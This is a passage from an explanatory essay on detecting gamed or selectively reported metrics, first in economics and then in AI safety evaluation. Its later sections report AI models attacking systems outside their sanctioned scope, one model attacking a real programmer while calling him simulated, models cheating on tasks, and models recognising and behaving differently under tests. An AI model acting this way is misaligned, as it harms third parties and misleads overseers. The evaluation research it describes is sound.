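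The Great Recession supports the same point without a model. Unemployment rose from below 5% to 10%, so the central bank plainly failed to offset the shock. It had cut its interest rate almost to zero and could hardly go lower. Masking should have been at its weakest, yet core inflation stayed above 1% for most of the period.

Del Negro and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes a credit shock affects inflation only by reducing demand. If expensive credit also led firms to raise prices, and more so after 1990, the two effects could have cancelled, leaving inflation flat even with a steep Phillips curve. Gordon's controls had the same problem. It is most serious for the financial crisis, which supplies much of the later evidence.

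Del Negro and colleagues also disagree with Barnichon and Mesters about how much of the flattening remains after accounting for steadier expectations. The answer depends partly on whether past inflation affects current inflation. Del Negro and colleagues found a large decline in the slope when they allowed current inflation to depend on both past inflation and forecasts, and a smaller decline when they allowed it to depend only on forecasts, as Barnichon and Mesters had.

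Del Negro and colleagues found that the link between unemployment and wages had weakened less than the link between unemployment and prices. This fits McLeay and Tenreyro's account, which predicts that policy should hide the wage link less thoroughly because central banks target prices. But it also fits Del Negro and colleagues' own explanation, that a tight labour market still raises firms' costs much as it used to and firms now pass less of the increase on to customers, perhaps because of foreign competition.

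On balance, masking explains only part of the flat curve. The regional estimates are good evidence that national data understate the effect of unemployment on inflation, but the response to credit shocks is good evidence that the effect is still small. It is less certain whether the effect was once much larger. Del Negro and colleagues think it was, while Hazell and colleagues believe that changing expectations created most of the curve's apparent steepness in the early 1980s.

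None of these studies has data from after 2019, so they all exclude the surge of 2021 and 2022, when US inflation reached its highest rate in about forty years. If the Phillips curve becomes steeper when workers are very scarce, as they were then, slopes estimated from earlier, quieter decades would be too small.

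## How gamed and selectively reported metrics are detected

Economists studying the Phillips curve could trust the inflation figures because the statisticians who compile them gain nothing from a low number. Many other figures are reported by people with a stake in the result, such as a bank rating the risk of its own loans or a teacher giving the test that decides whether the school gets a bonus. Researchers in economics and education have developed ways to check whether such figures still measure what they used to, and whether unfavorable ones have been left out.

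### Comparing a targeted measure with an untargeted one

The most direct check compares the targeted metric with a second measure of the same thing, one that nobody had a reason to improve. If the targeted metric improves much more than the second measure, its link to the goal has probably weakened.

In the 1990s, students in Texas had to pass a state test to graduate from high school, and the results also affected the evaluations of teachers and principals. Teachers gave the test to their own students. The state published the questions afterwards and used very similar ones the next year. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

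Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared these gains with Texas students' results on a national test that carried no rewards or penalties. They measured changes in average scores in standard deviations because the two tests use different scales. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the national test rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white students and 0.15 for students of colour. On the state test, the gains ranged from 0.31 for white students to 0.49 for the group that improved most. Well over half of the improvement on the state test therefore did not appear on the national one.

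The two tests also showed different racial gaps in reading. In 1998 the gap between white and black fourth graders was one standard deviation on the national test, slightly larger than in 1994. On the state test it was about half as large and shrinking. Klein and colleagues think schools with many poor and minority students may have spent more time drilling for the state test. Some students may also have come close to the maximum score, which would narrow the gap without any drilling. But a ceiling on scores would have reduced the state gains, so it cannot explain why they were so large.

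In a smaller study, about 2,000 fifth graders at 20 Texas schools took the state tests and, a few weeks later, three tests with no stakes. State maths scores correlated at 0.46 with scores on the no-stakes maths test among individual students, but at only 0.02 among school averages. Averages usually correlate more strongly than individual scores because averaging removes much of the random error, and school averages on the three no-stakes tests correlated with each other at 0.71 to 0.88. Coaching could explain the near-zero correlation if some schools did much more of it than others, because differences between schools would then mostly reflect coaching, while differences between classmates would still reflect skill. With only 20 schools, however, a correlation of 0.02 is compatible with true values from about −0.43 to +0.46, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from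 a sample that did not represent the state.

This kind of comparison gives a false alarm if the two tests cover different material. Texas schools might have taught the state's own curriculum better without improving the skills that the national test measures. Students may also try less hard when nothing depends on the result, but this would not distort the gains if their effort stayed the same from year to year.

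Some of an improvement can be real even when one measure shows a much larger gain than another. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* compares Klein and colleagues' study with an earlier one from the same research organisation, RAND, which had celebrated Texas's gains on the national test. The two studies agree in part, since Klein and colleagues also found that Texas fourth graders improved more in maths on the national test than students elsewhere, though their gains on the state test were much larger.

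### When the same banks produce both measures

The comparison is more convincing if the two measures differ only in whether they have consequences. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) reports such a case in Germany. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, to absorb losses. From 2007, a bank could use its own statistical models to estimate each borrower's probability of default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed.

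Of the 1,603 banks in the study, only 45 large ones chose this option. Supervisors approved their models one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose estimates determined its capital and others whose estimates did not.

Many firms borrowed from more than one of these banks, so Behn and colleagues could compare two estimates for the same firm in the same year. The estimates were 22–29% lower when they were used to set capital requirements. Each pair of estimates concerned one firm, so differences between borrowers can't explain the gap. It remained when the researchers allowed for some banks being more optimistic than others.

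The banks' default estimates averaged 1.8% for loans where the estimates determined capital requirements and 2.6% for other loans, yet the first group defaulted more often in every year from 2008 to 2012. The banks also charged more interest on that group, an average of 8.8% compared with 7.9%, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. Supervisors did not see the interest rates, so banks had no reason to adjust them to influence supervisors.

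The banks don't seem to have simply lowered the risk estimates on their existing loans. Behn and colleagues found no significant change in a borrower's estimated probability of default when a loan moved to the new system. But in 2009, estimates for loans issued in the year after the reform understated actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans issued the year before. There was no such difference among loans whose estimates had no effect on capital requirements. Loan officers may have stopped recording unfavourable impressions that a supervisor could not check.

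If people are gaming a metric, it should be furthest from the truth where they gain most from changing it. Under the capital formula, banks gain most from a small reduction in the estimate for the safest borrowers. Behn and colleagues divided the loans under the new system into four equal groups by the bank's estimate.

| Estimated probability of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital required per €100 of unsecured lending | Capital required if based on actual defaults |
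|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Honest banks would also produce part of this pattern. When loans are sorted by their estimates, many estimates that are too low by chance end up in the top row, just as picking the best of ten versions of a model favours lucky scores. But chance errors alone would make the estimates in the bottom row too high, and those were too low as well. When Behn and colleagues classified firms by an average of different banks' estimates, which reduces the role of chance, underreporting was only about 7% greater for relatively safe firms than for relatively risky ones. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower estimates for the same firm, as we would expect if banks were gaming the estimates.

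A recession could cause a false alarm, because a model fitted to good years will underestimate defaults in bad ones. The study covers a recession, but the estimates that did not affect capital were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

Selection is harder to rule out. A bank whose model happens to be too optimistic about a firm needs less capital to lend to it, and is therefore more likely to win its business. The new loans would then have risk estimates that were too low even if every bank reported honestly. The interest rates are evidence against this explanation, since a bank that sincerely thought a firm unusually safe would probably have charged it less. However, the researchers had to infer the rates from other records, and could do so for only a small part of their sample.

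### Checking whether an old prediction rule still works

Sometimes no good untargeted measure exists, but a rule for predicting the outcome from the metric was estimated before the incentives changed. If people have since found ways to improve the metric without reducing the risk, the old rule will predict less harm than occurs. The Lucas critique gives a reason to expect such failures.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. A lender that keeps a loan has good reason to find out whether the borrower's job is secure or an appraiser has overvalued the house. In the early 2000s, lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors who saw only recorded facts, such as the borrower's credit score, so the lenders had less reason to look into anything else.

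The interest rates fit this account. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, by Rajan, Seru and Vig, reports in its 2009 draft that credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the house's value explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. The figures below come from the same draft.

The researchers fitted a default model to loans issued from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, but the model predicted only about 6%. For loans issued in 2006, its predictions were too low by 25.5 percentage points.

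Errors this large leave little doubt that the rule had stopped working. With less data, a smaller error could be due to chance, and a structural-break test can help to decide. The best known is the one that the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. The analyst fits the rule separately to the data from before and after the change, then fits a single rule to all the data, and compares the errors:

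F = [(E − E₁ − E₂)/k] / [(E₁ + E₂)/(n − 2k)]

E is the sum of squared errors from the single rule, and E₁ and E₂ are the sums from the separate rules. The rule has k coefficients, and there are n cases in total. Suppose each period has 50 cases and the rule has two coefficients. If E₁ is 40, E₂ is 44 and E is 100, F is about 9.1. If the rule had not changed, F would exceed 3.1 only 5% of the time.

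This calculation assumes the analyst knew the date of the change in advance. Someone who tries many dates and reports the largest break will often find one by chance. For a rule with one coefficient and plenty of data, the 5% threshold rises from 3.8 to almost 9 if the analyst searches the middle 70% of the period.

A break shows that the relationship changed, but many things besides gaming can change it. In the mortgage study, the most obvious other explanation is the fall in house prices. To test it, Rajan and colleagues gave their model the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no lender could have known, and re-estimated the model every year with the latest data. The shortfall dropped from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans, so house prices explain much of it, but not all. They explain even less of the errors for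 loans issued from 2001 to 2004, since prices had not yet fallen when most of those loans defaulted.

As the researchers expected, the errors were also largest among borrowers with low credit scores and, from 2003, among those who had provided little documentation. These are the cases in which a lender's own enquiries matter most. As a check, the researchers used earlier loans with little documentation to predict defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000, before selling loans had become so common, and the average error was close to zero.

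Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, found, however, that default models continued to fail after 2008, when the kind of sale that Rajan and colleagues blamed, through private mortgage securities, had almost disappeared. They fitted a model to the mortgages issued in each year from 2004 to 2016, then used it to predict defaults among mortgages from each of the other years. A model fitted to 2009 home-purchase loans predicted 42% too many defaults among 2015 loans, even when it included the actual later changes in house prices, unemployment and interest rates. A more flexible machine-learning method usually did worse.

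The models did much better when conditions were stable. A simpler model fitted to 2012 home-purchase loans, without any information about later economic conditions, came within 20% of the actual number of defaults in each of the next four years. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in the economy and in what borrowers expected from it.

The later failures show that a failed prediction is weak evidence of gaming on its own. They don't refute the earlier study, because several of its findings are specific to lenders' incentives. But the reassuring check covers only loans from 1999 and 2000, so it cannot show how far the model would have drifted by 2006 if lenders had not changed their behaviour.

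Incentives could have caused the break without anyone falsifying a number. In the explanation by Rajan and colleagues, a borrower's credit score can be accurate, but lenders had stopped turning away people with acceptable scores and unacceptable circumstances. A structural-break test can therefore detect a change in selection as well as a weakened metric.

### Looking for a pile-up at the threshold

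Many targets have a pass mark, such as the four-hour limit in English emergency departments, and people whose results are close to it have the strongest reason to act. Illness does not change at four hours, so without a target the number of patients should change only gradually from one ten-minute interval of waiting time to the next. A sudden change at four hours is evidence that the target affected either the waits or the records.

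The next table uses invented numbers to show two cases involving patients who would have waited slightly longer than the limit. In the first, staff deal with half of these patients just before the limit, or falsely record that they did. In the second, staff leave half of them out of the records.

| Waiting time | No reaction to the target | Half of the late patients moved under the limit | Half of the late patients missing |
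|---|---|---|---|
| 3h40 to 3h50 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| 3h50 to 4h00 | 60 | 117 | 60 |
| 4h00 to 4h10 | 58 | 29 | 29 |
| 4h10 to 4h20 | 56 | 28 | 28 |

Moving patients under the limit and selective reporting both produce a sharp drop at four hours, but only moving patients creates a pile-up before it. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the "no reaction" column from waits further from the limit, which requires a lot of data.

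In 2008 the economist Justin McCrary published what has become a standard test for such jumps. It fits a smooth curve to the data on each side of the threshold and compares the heights of the two curves at the threshold. McCrary found no clear jump at the winning mark in elections to the US House of Representatives, where candidates cannot control their vote totals precisely. But in votes on bills within the House, narrow wins were much more common than narrow losses. Party leaders often know roughly how many supporters they have and can work to win over the last few.

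The extra votes in the House and the result were both real. Bunching can also reflect real improvement if hospital staff hurry to treat patients close to the limit, or if an AI developer reduces a model's risk just enough to get under a ceiling. The test detects a response to the threshold, which may be control, gaming or selective reporting. To distinguish real improvement from gaming, an analyst needs an untargeted measure for the cases just inside the limit, such as those patients' own reports of how long they waited.

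Values can pile up at a threshold for reasons other than gaming. Kiefer and Mayock mention that US regulations used to require a full appraisal for mortgages above $250,000. A pile-up of loans at exactly $250,000 might mean that borrowers were avoiding appraisals, but people also like to borrow round sums. An analyst could check for similar pile-ups at $200,000 and $300,000, or see whether the one at $250,000 shrank after October 2019, when regulators raised the limit to $400,000.

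The test can also miss gaming. A school that coaches all its students will raise scores both well above and well below the pass mark, so no jump appears there. The jump may also disappear if some people push cases over the threshold while others push a similar number back.

### Correcting for unseen cases

A gap in the records shows roughly where the missing cases should be, but analysts more often see only the cases that someone chose to keep, such as the students a university admits. James Heckman developed the best-known correction for this kind of selection in the 1970s. It is often used to study women's wages, which researchers observe only for women who have paid work. Women who could earn little may be less likely to take a job, so the observed wages may not represent what all women could earn.

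The method combines an equation for the outcome with an equation for whether anyone observes it. The following example applies it to invented AI models without mitigation. As before, risk is

r = κc + u

A developer releases a model if

a + bc + gz + v > 0

Here z is something that affects release but not risk, and a, b and g are constants. The term v stands for the developer's other reasons for releasing or withholding the model, which outsiders cannot see. It has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If developers notice dangers that outsiders don't, u and v are negatively correlated, and the released models are safer than one would predict from their capability alone.

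Heckman's method assumes that u and v follow a joint normal distribution. The average of v among released models, called M here, then depends only on the share of similar models that developers release. It is 0.195 if they release 90% and 0.798 if they release 50%, because a stricter choice requires stronger reasons for release. If u has a standard deviation of 20 and its correlation with v is −0.8, the average risk of released models is

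κc − 16M

Suppose κ, the slope of risk on capability, is 0.5, and developers release 90% of models with a capability of 40 but only 50% of those with a capability of 80. Without selection, the average risks would be 20 and 40. Among released models, the averages are 16.9 and 27.2, so the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.26.

Suppose that some of the stronger models had release dates fixed by contract, and that developers released 90% of these. Their average risk is 36.9, compared with 27.2 for equally capable models without contracts. Dividing the difference of about 9.7 by the difference in M of about 0.6 gives 16, the size of the selection effect. Adding 16M back to each group's average restores the original risks of 20 and 40, and therefore the true slope.

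The contracts serve as z. Without such a variable, M depends only on capability, so the analyst has to separate two effects of capability. This is still possible because M is slightly curved while κc is linear. But across release rates from 16% to 84%, M is so close to linear that its correlation with capability is about 0.995 in absolute value. With five equally large groups of models spread over that range, the estimate of κ would be nearly ten times as uncertain as if M were unrelated to capability. The estimate would also depend entirely on the assumptions of linearity and normality.

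A correction that differs clearly from zero is evidence of selection, but a bad choice of z can produce one even without selection. If customers who insist on a fixed date also connect their models to more dangerous tools, the contracted models will be riskier because of the tools, and the method will wrongly attribute the difference to selective release. The safest choice of z is a lottery, which is why Dawes's proposal to admit some students at random would have been useful.

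### Worst-case bounds

An analyst without a believable z can still work out how much the missing cases could matter. Suppose developers trained 20 models and released 12, of which 2 failed a safety test. The failure rate among released models is about 17%. Outsiders don't know how the other 8 would have done, so the rate among all 20 could be anywhere from 10%, if all 8 would have passed, to 50%, if all 8 would have failed.

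These limits, which the economist Charles Manski did much to develop, hold regardless of why developers withheld the models. The distance between the limits always equals the share of missing cases, here 8 in 20, or 40 percentage points. Testing each withheld model narrows the range by 5 points.

Bounds also show whether the data can settle a comparison. Suppose ten of the models are more capable and ten are less capable.

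| | Trained | Released | Released models that failed | Possible failure rate among all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable | 10 | 5 | 1 | 10% to 60% |
| Less capable | 10 | 7 | 1 | 10% to 40% |

The failure rate of the more capable models could be anywhere from 30 percentage points lower to 50 points higher than that of the less capable ones, so the data are not enough to tell which group fails more often.

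The range narrows if we also assume that withheld models fail at least as often as released ones of similar capability. The failure rate is then at least 20% in the more capable group and at least about 14% in the less capable one, but the difference between the groups could still be anything from −20 to about +46 percentage points.

Bounds measure how much selection could affect the failure rate, but they do not show whether selection happened. A wide range is therefore not evidence that developers hid bad results, since they may have withheld the 8 models for commercial reasons. The bounds are also calculated from the test results as reported, so they do not correct for a metric that developers have gamed. Calculating them also requires knowing how many models were trained. If developers had trained 40 models instead of 20, the same 12 released models and 2 failures would be compatible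 with any failure rate from 5% to 75%.

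## How the methods apply to AI models

Economists learned most about the Phillips curve from variation that the central bank had not chosen in response to inflation, such as a slump in a single city. Studying AI models in the same way requires differences in capability or mitigation that no developer chose because of a model's risk. Economists have to wait for such variation to occur, but AI developers can create it by copying a model, changing one thing and testing both versions.

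### Using accidental variation as an instrument

Recall the developer that gives up capability when testing turns up unexpected risk, u. A model's capability relative to plan was x = −u + v, where v stood for departures from the plan that had nothing to do with risk. The true effect of capability, κ, was 0.5, so risk relative to the tolerated level was

r = 0.5x + u = 0.5u + 0.5v

When u and v varied equally, the observer's plot was flat. An observer who knows v can use it as an instrument and calculate

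Cov(r, v)/Cov(x, v) = 0.5 Var(v)/Var(v) = 0.5

The unexpected risk drops out because it is unrelated to v.

Suppose new chips arrive early for half of the developer's projects, which adds 10 points of capability, and late for the other half, which subtracts 10 points. The planned capability is still 60 and the tolerated risk is still 10.

| Chips | Unexpected risk found in testing | Capability as released | Risk as released |
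|---|---|---|---|
| Early | +10 | 60 | 20 |
| Early | −10 | 80 | 10 |
| Late | +10 | 40 | 10 |
| Late | −10 | 60 | 0 |

Across the four models, capability and risk are uncorrelated. But the models with early chips average 70 on capability and 15 on risk, while those with late chips average 50 and 5. Dividing the difference in risk (10) by the difference in capability (20) gives 0.5.

A credible v is harder to find, because the chips must affect risk only through capability. If a late delivery also left less time for safety training, adding 4 units of risk, the difference in risk would shrink to 6 and the estimate to 0.3.

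The developer in this example also gives every model the same mitigation. If it instead added enough mitigation to offset 60% of the effect of any extra capability, the models with early chips would be only 4 units riskier, and the estimate would be 0.2, which is the effect of capability after the developer has reacted to it. An instrument for capability removes the bias that comes from trading capability against risk, but to estimate the effect of capability without the developer's reaction, the observer also needs evidence about the mitigation itself.

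### Testing one model with and without a mitigation

The most direct way to measure how well a mitigation works is to test the same model with and without it, which keeps capability and training data the same in both tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a comparison of this kind. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, AISI researchers Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The instructions listed the networks the model was allowed to attack. The researchers recorded whether it went outside those networks and tried to slip malicious code into other people's software (a supply-chain attack). Another AI model simulated the responses of every computer and website,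 so no real systems were at risk.

In one variant, Souly and colleagues added a single sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs (52%) without the sentence and in 4 of 49 (8%) with it. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for this reduction of 44 percentage points would be about 28 to 60, but the real uncertainty is larger because the runs came from only ten scenarios. Souly and colleagues picked these scenarios because GPT-6 Astra misbehaved most often in them, so 52% is not its typical rate. The comparison is still fair because both sets of runs used the same scenarios.

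OpenAI's main mitigation against such attacks is a set of cyber classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous activity. AISI kept them off throughout to see the full range of the model's behaviour. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of what the team saw, but they report no matching runs with the classifiers on, so it is unknown how much would have been blocked.

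Switching off the filters also doesn't produce an unmitigated model, because the model keeps the effects of its safety training. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators might get versions without safety training, mainly to give them an advantage over attackers. Testing these versions would come closer to revealing the structural effect, but the results would be of less interest to a customer who wants to know the present level of risk, because the versions would be further from anything the public uses.

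Tests with safeguards off can measure capability as well as behaviour. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to take over a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The two Astra models can therefore be told apart by time but not by success rate. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The network had no human defenders, and a faulty router setting made the attack easier than AISI intended.

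Even with the safeguards off, a failed attack doesn't prove that a model can't carry it out. Barnett and Thiergart cite an older test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With better tools, the same model exploited 71%, and 100% when it could try repeatedly. If some models in a plot get better tools than others, the models' positions on the capability axis are wrong as well.

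### What a comparison of two models can show

AISI ran its supply-chain test on three OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, so they are good evidence of how these models behave in this test.

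They are much weaker evidence about capability in general. Even if capability had no effect, risk would rise with capability across three models one time in six by chance. The models also differ in several ways at once. Irregular, a company that tests hacking ability, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in one of its test suites, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model may have attacked less often partly because it was less able to. The two may also have had different safety training, and we can't calculate how much each cause contributed from a single gap between them.

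A different test can reverse the models' ranking. OpenAI reports that in realistic simulations of browsing and office work, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious incidents in 54,218 tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol in one such simulation.

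Both results may be right, because a model can behave well in an office and badly in a difficult hacking exercise. Alternatively, OpenAI's training may have improved behaviour mostly in situations like those in its own tests. AISI based its test on incidents from the previous months, so OpenAI had little time to tune the model to it. If training had this narrower effect, the contrast between the results would resemble the one between the Texas state test and the national test.

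AISI later ran the test on more models and studied their written reasoning to see why they stopped short of an attack. The next table gives the results from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
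| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at the bottom have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it saw no workable way to attack, while Opus 5.5 mostly judged the attack to be wrong. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 with the same training might therefore score much worse. A model's written reasons may not be the real causes of its behaviour, but they provide some evidence about the roles of capability and mitigation, which the scores alone don't.

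Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute this to better alignment, because the newer models also recognised much more often that the exercise was a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have attacked more often than in real use.

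### Changing what a model believes about the test

Researchers can measure the effect of such beliefs by changing them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave two Anthropic models a task they could complete by cheating. In one condition, the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%.

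Without the added sentence, the newer model appears to be the more honest one, at 34% compared with 57%. But suppose that Fable 5.2 recognises the test unaided in 46% of runs and then cheats 7% of the time, and that it otherwise cheats exactly as often as Fable 5.1. Its overall rate would be

0.46 × 7% + 0.54 × 57% = 34%

The whole improvement could therefore come from recognising the test. The calculation assumes that a model reacts in the same way whether it works out that it is being tested or reads this in the instructions, and nobody knows whether 46% is realistic. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

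The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But they fit another observation in the same post, that Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its scoring, where a model had less reason to suspect a trap.

Järviniemi and colleagues varied a different belief. During a real AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 had tried to attack an actual programmer while claiming that the programmer was simulated. The researchers recreated the situation in a simulation and added random combinations of up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the programmer was a real person with no part in the test. When the notes contained about four of these pieces, Mythos 5 usually answered, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued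 to attack in every run, even when the notes contained all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A safety metric based on the model's answers would have improved steadily as the researchers added information to the notes, while the model's behaviour stayed the same. The researchers changed only the notes, so they could be sure that the added information caused the better answers.

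### Randomised training, staggered dates and languages

A developer could apply the same logic by training several copies of a model with randomly assigned amounts of computing power and safety training. With the invented values used so far (κ at 0.5 and one unit of risk removed per unit of mitigation), copies with capabilities of 40 and 80 would have risks of 20 and 40 without mitigation, and 0 and 20 with 20 units of it. The developer could find κ by comparing copies with equal mitigation, and the effect of mitigation by comparing copies with equal capability. If mitigation halved the risk instead of subtracting a fixed amount, the risks with mitigation would be 10 and 20, and the same comparisons would show the difference.

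Random assignment matters because engineers would otherwise give the most safety training to the copies that worried them most. No developer seems to have published such an experiment on its largest models, which are very expensive to train. The experiment is more practical on small models, since the automated researchers described earlier needed about half an hour of training per attempt. But a result for small models carries over to large ones only if capability has the same effect at both sizes.

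When a company adds a mitigation to its products on different dates, comparing the products can sometimes replace an experiment. Suppose two products each have 8 incidents a month, and the company adds a filter to the first in March and to the second in June. In April, the first has 3 incidents and the second has 7. The second product had no filter yet, so its decline of 1 is an estimate of how much the first would have declined without the filter. The first declined by 5, so the filter prevented about 4 incidents a month.

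This works only if the dates had nothing to do with risk. If the company began with the first product because its incidents had just jumped, some of the decline might have happened without the filter. Real dates usually have this problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra involving tools after it determined on 7 August that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. Comparing Astra before and after that date would mix the effect of monitoring with the effect of whatever had alarmed the company. A date set by the order in which engineers happened to upgrade the servers would be more useful.

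Researchers could use languages and task areas as economists used cities to study the Phillips curve. In an invented example, a company sets each model's mitigation based on its results in English and applies the same amount in every language. The weaker model gets 10 units and the stronger one 30, which brings both to a risk of 10 in English. In Swahili, other causes add 10 units of risk for both.

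| | Capability in English | Risk in English | Capability in Swahili | Risk in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 40 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Stronger model | 80 | 10 | 70 | 15 |

The gap in capability between the models is 20 points wider in Swahili than in English, and the gap in risk is 10 units wider. Dividing 10 by 20 gives 0.5, the true effect. The company's policy cancels out because it is the same for a given model in both languages, just as national interest rates canceled out in the comparison between cities.

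The method can fail because it assumes that mitigation works equally well everywhere. If only half of the mitigation carried over to Swahili, the risks there would be 10 and 30, and the estimate would be 1.0, twice the true value. An observer could check the assumption by testing each model in both languages with and without its safeguards. Researchers don't seem to have tried this design on AI safety scores yet.

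### Held-out metrics and how they wear out

All these designs require a metric that still tracks risk, and one way to protect a metric is to keep it out of training. Monitors can search a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines from September 2026, covers training that rewards models for their results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under these guidelines, the automated graders that help set the rewards should not see the chain of thought.

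OpenAI's policy is not to grade a model's reasoning during training, because the model may learn to write misleading reasoning, as the company explains in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. Graders accidentally saw the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI examined whether this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with its analysis. An outsider who relied only on the policy would have wrongly treated the metric as held out from training.

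A metric kept out of the rewards can also still affect release decisions. The same guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further work. If a developer measures recognition by reading the chain of thought, the thresholds will favour models that don't mention suspecting a test, including any that suspect one but don't write it down. This pressure is weaker than rewarding silence directly, but it repeats with every model.

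A held-out test becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody trains on it, because each score gives developers some information about the test. Suppose a model's true and measured failure rates are both 12%, and a developer tries 20 small changes to it. None affects the true rate, but each raises or lowers the measured rate on a fixed set of test requests by half a percentage point. The developer keeps the ten that lower it. If their effects add up, the measured rate falls to 7% while the true rate stays at 12%.

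A new set of requests would expose the error. The evaluator could also slow the error's growth by limiting how often the developer sees a score, or by adding random noise to it. If the noise in each comparison had a standard deviation of 2 points, the developer would keep about six of the ten helpful-looking changes and four of the ten harmful-looking ones, and the score would drift by only about 1 point. But the developer would also find it harder to notice small changes that really work.

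### How many models an observer needs

Some studies correlate scores across very few models. If the observed correlation among 14 models is zero, its 95% interval runs from about −0.53 to +0.53, so the true correlation could be substantial in either direction. With the eight models in AISI's later test, the interval would run from −0.70 to +0.70. Narrowing it to ±0.2 would take about 97 independent models.

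Running each model more often doesn't make up for having few independent models. AISI's hundred scenarios give a fairly precise rate for each model, but there are only eight models, and several come from the same company and probably share much of their training.

Detecting an effect with an instrument takes even more data when there is little accidental variation. In the example with the chips, where u and v vary equally, an observer would need about 30 models for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of 0.5. If the variance of v were one ninth that of u, the observer would need about 280. Economists faced the same problem when central banks' policy became more systematic, which left less accidental variation to use as an instrument. If AI developers adopt similar safeguards and respond to the same warning signs at the same time, safety may improve, but outsiders will have less accidental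 variation to learn from.

Large differences between companies are not a good substitute. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI's view that differences in how well models resist jailbreaks usually depend on how much effort a company has put into its defences. Companies choose how much effort to make, often with their own models' risks in mind.

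An observer may therefore have to choose between a precise correlation that is biased and a clean experiment with a wide margin of error. Economists have studied a related choice. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, conclude that policy-makers who want protection against bad outcomes should prefer an unbiased but noisy estimate of a policy's effect to a precise one with moderate bias. They also recommend a policy rule that allows for the noise. In the simplest case, if a policy has an estimated effect X with standard error σ, and y is the change that the policy-maker wants, the rule is to apply

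yX/(X² + σ²)

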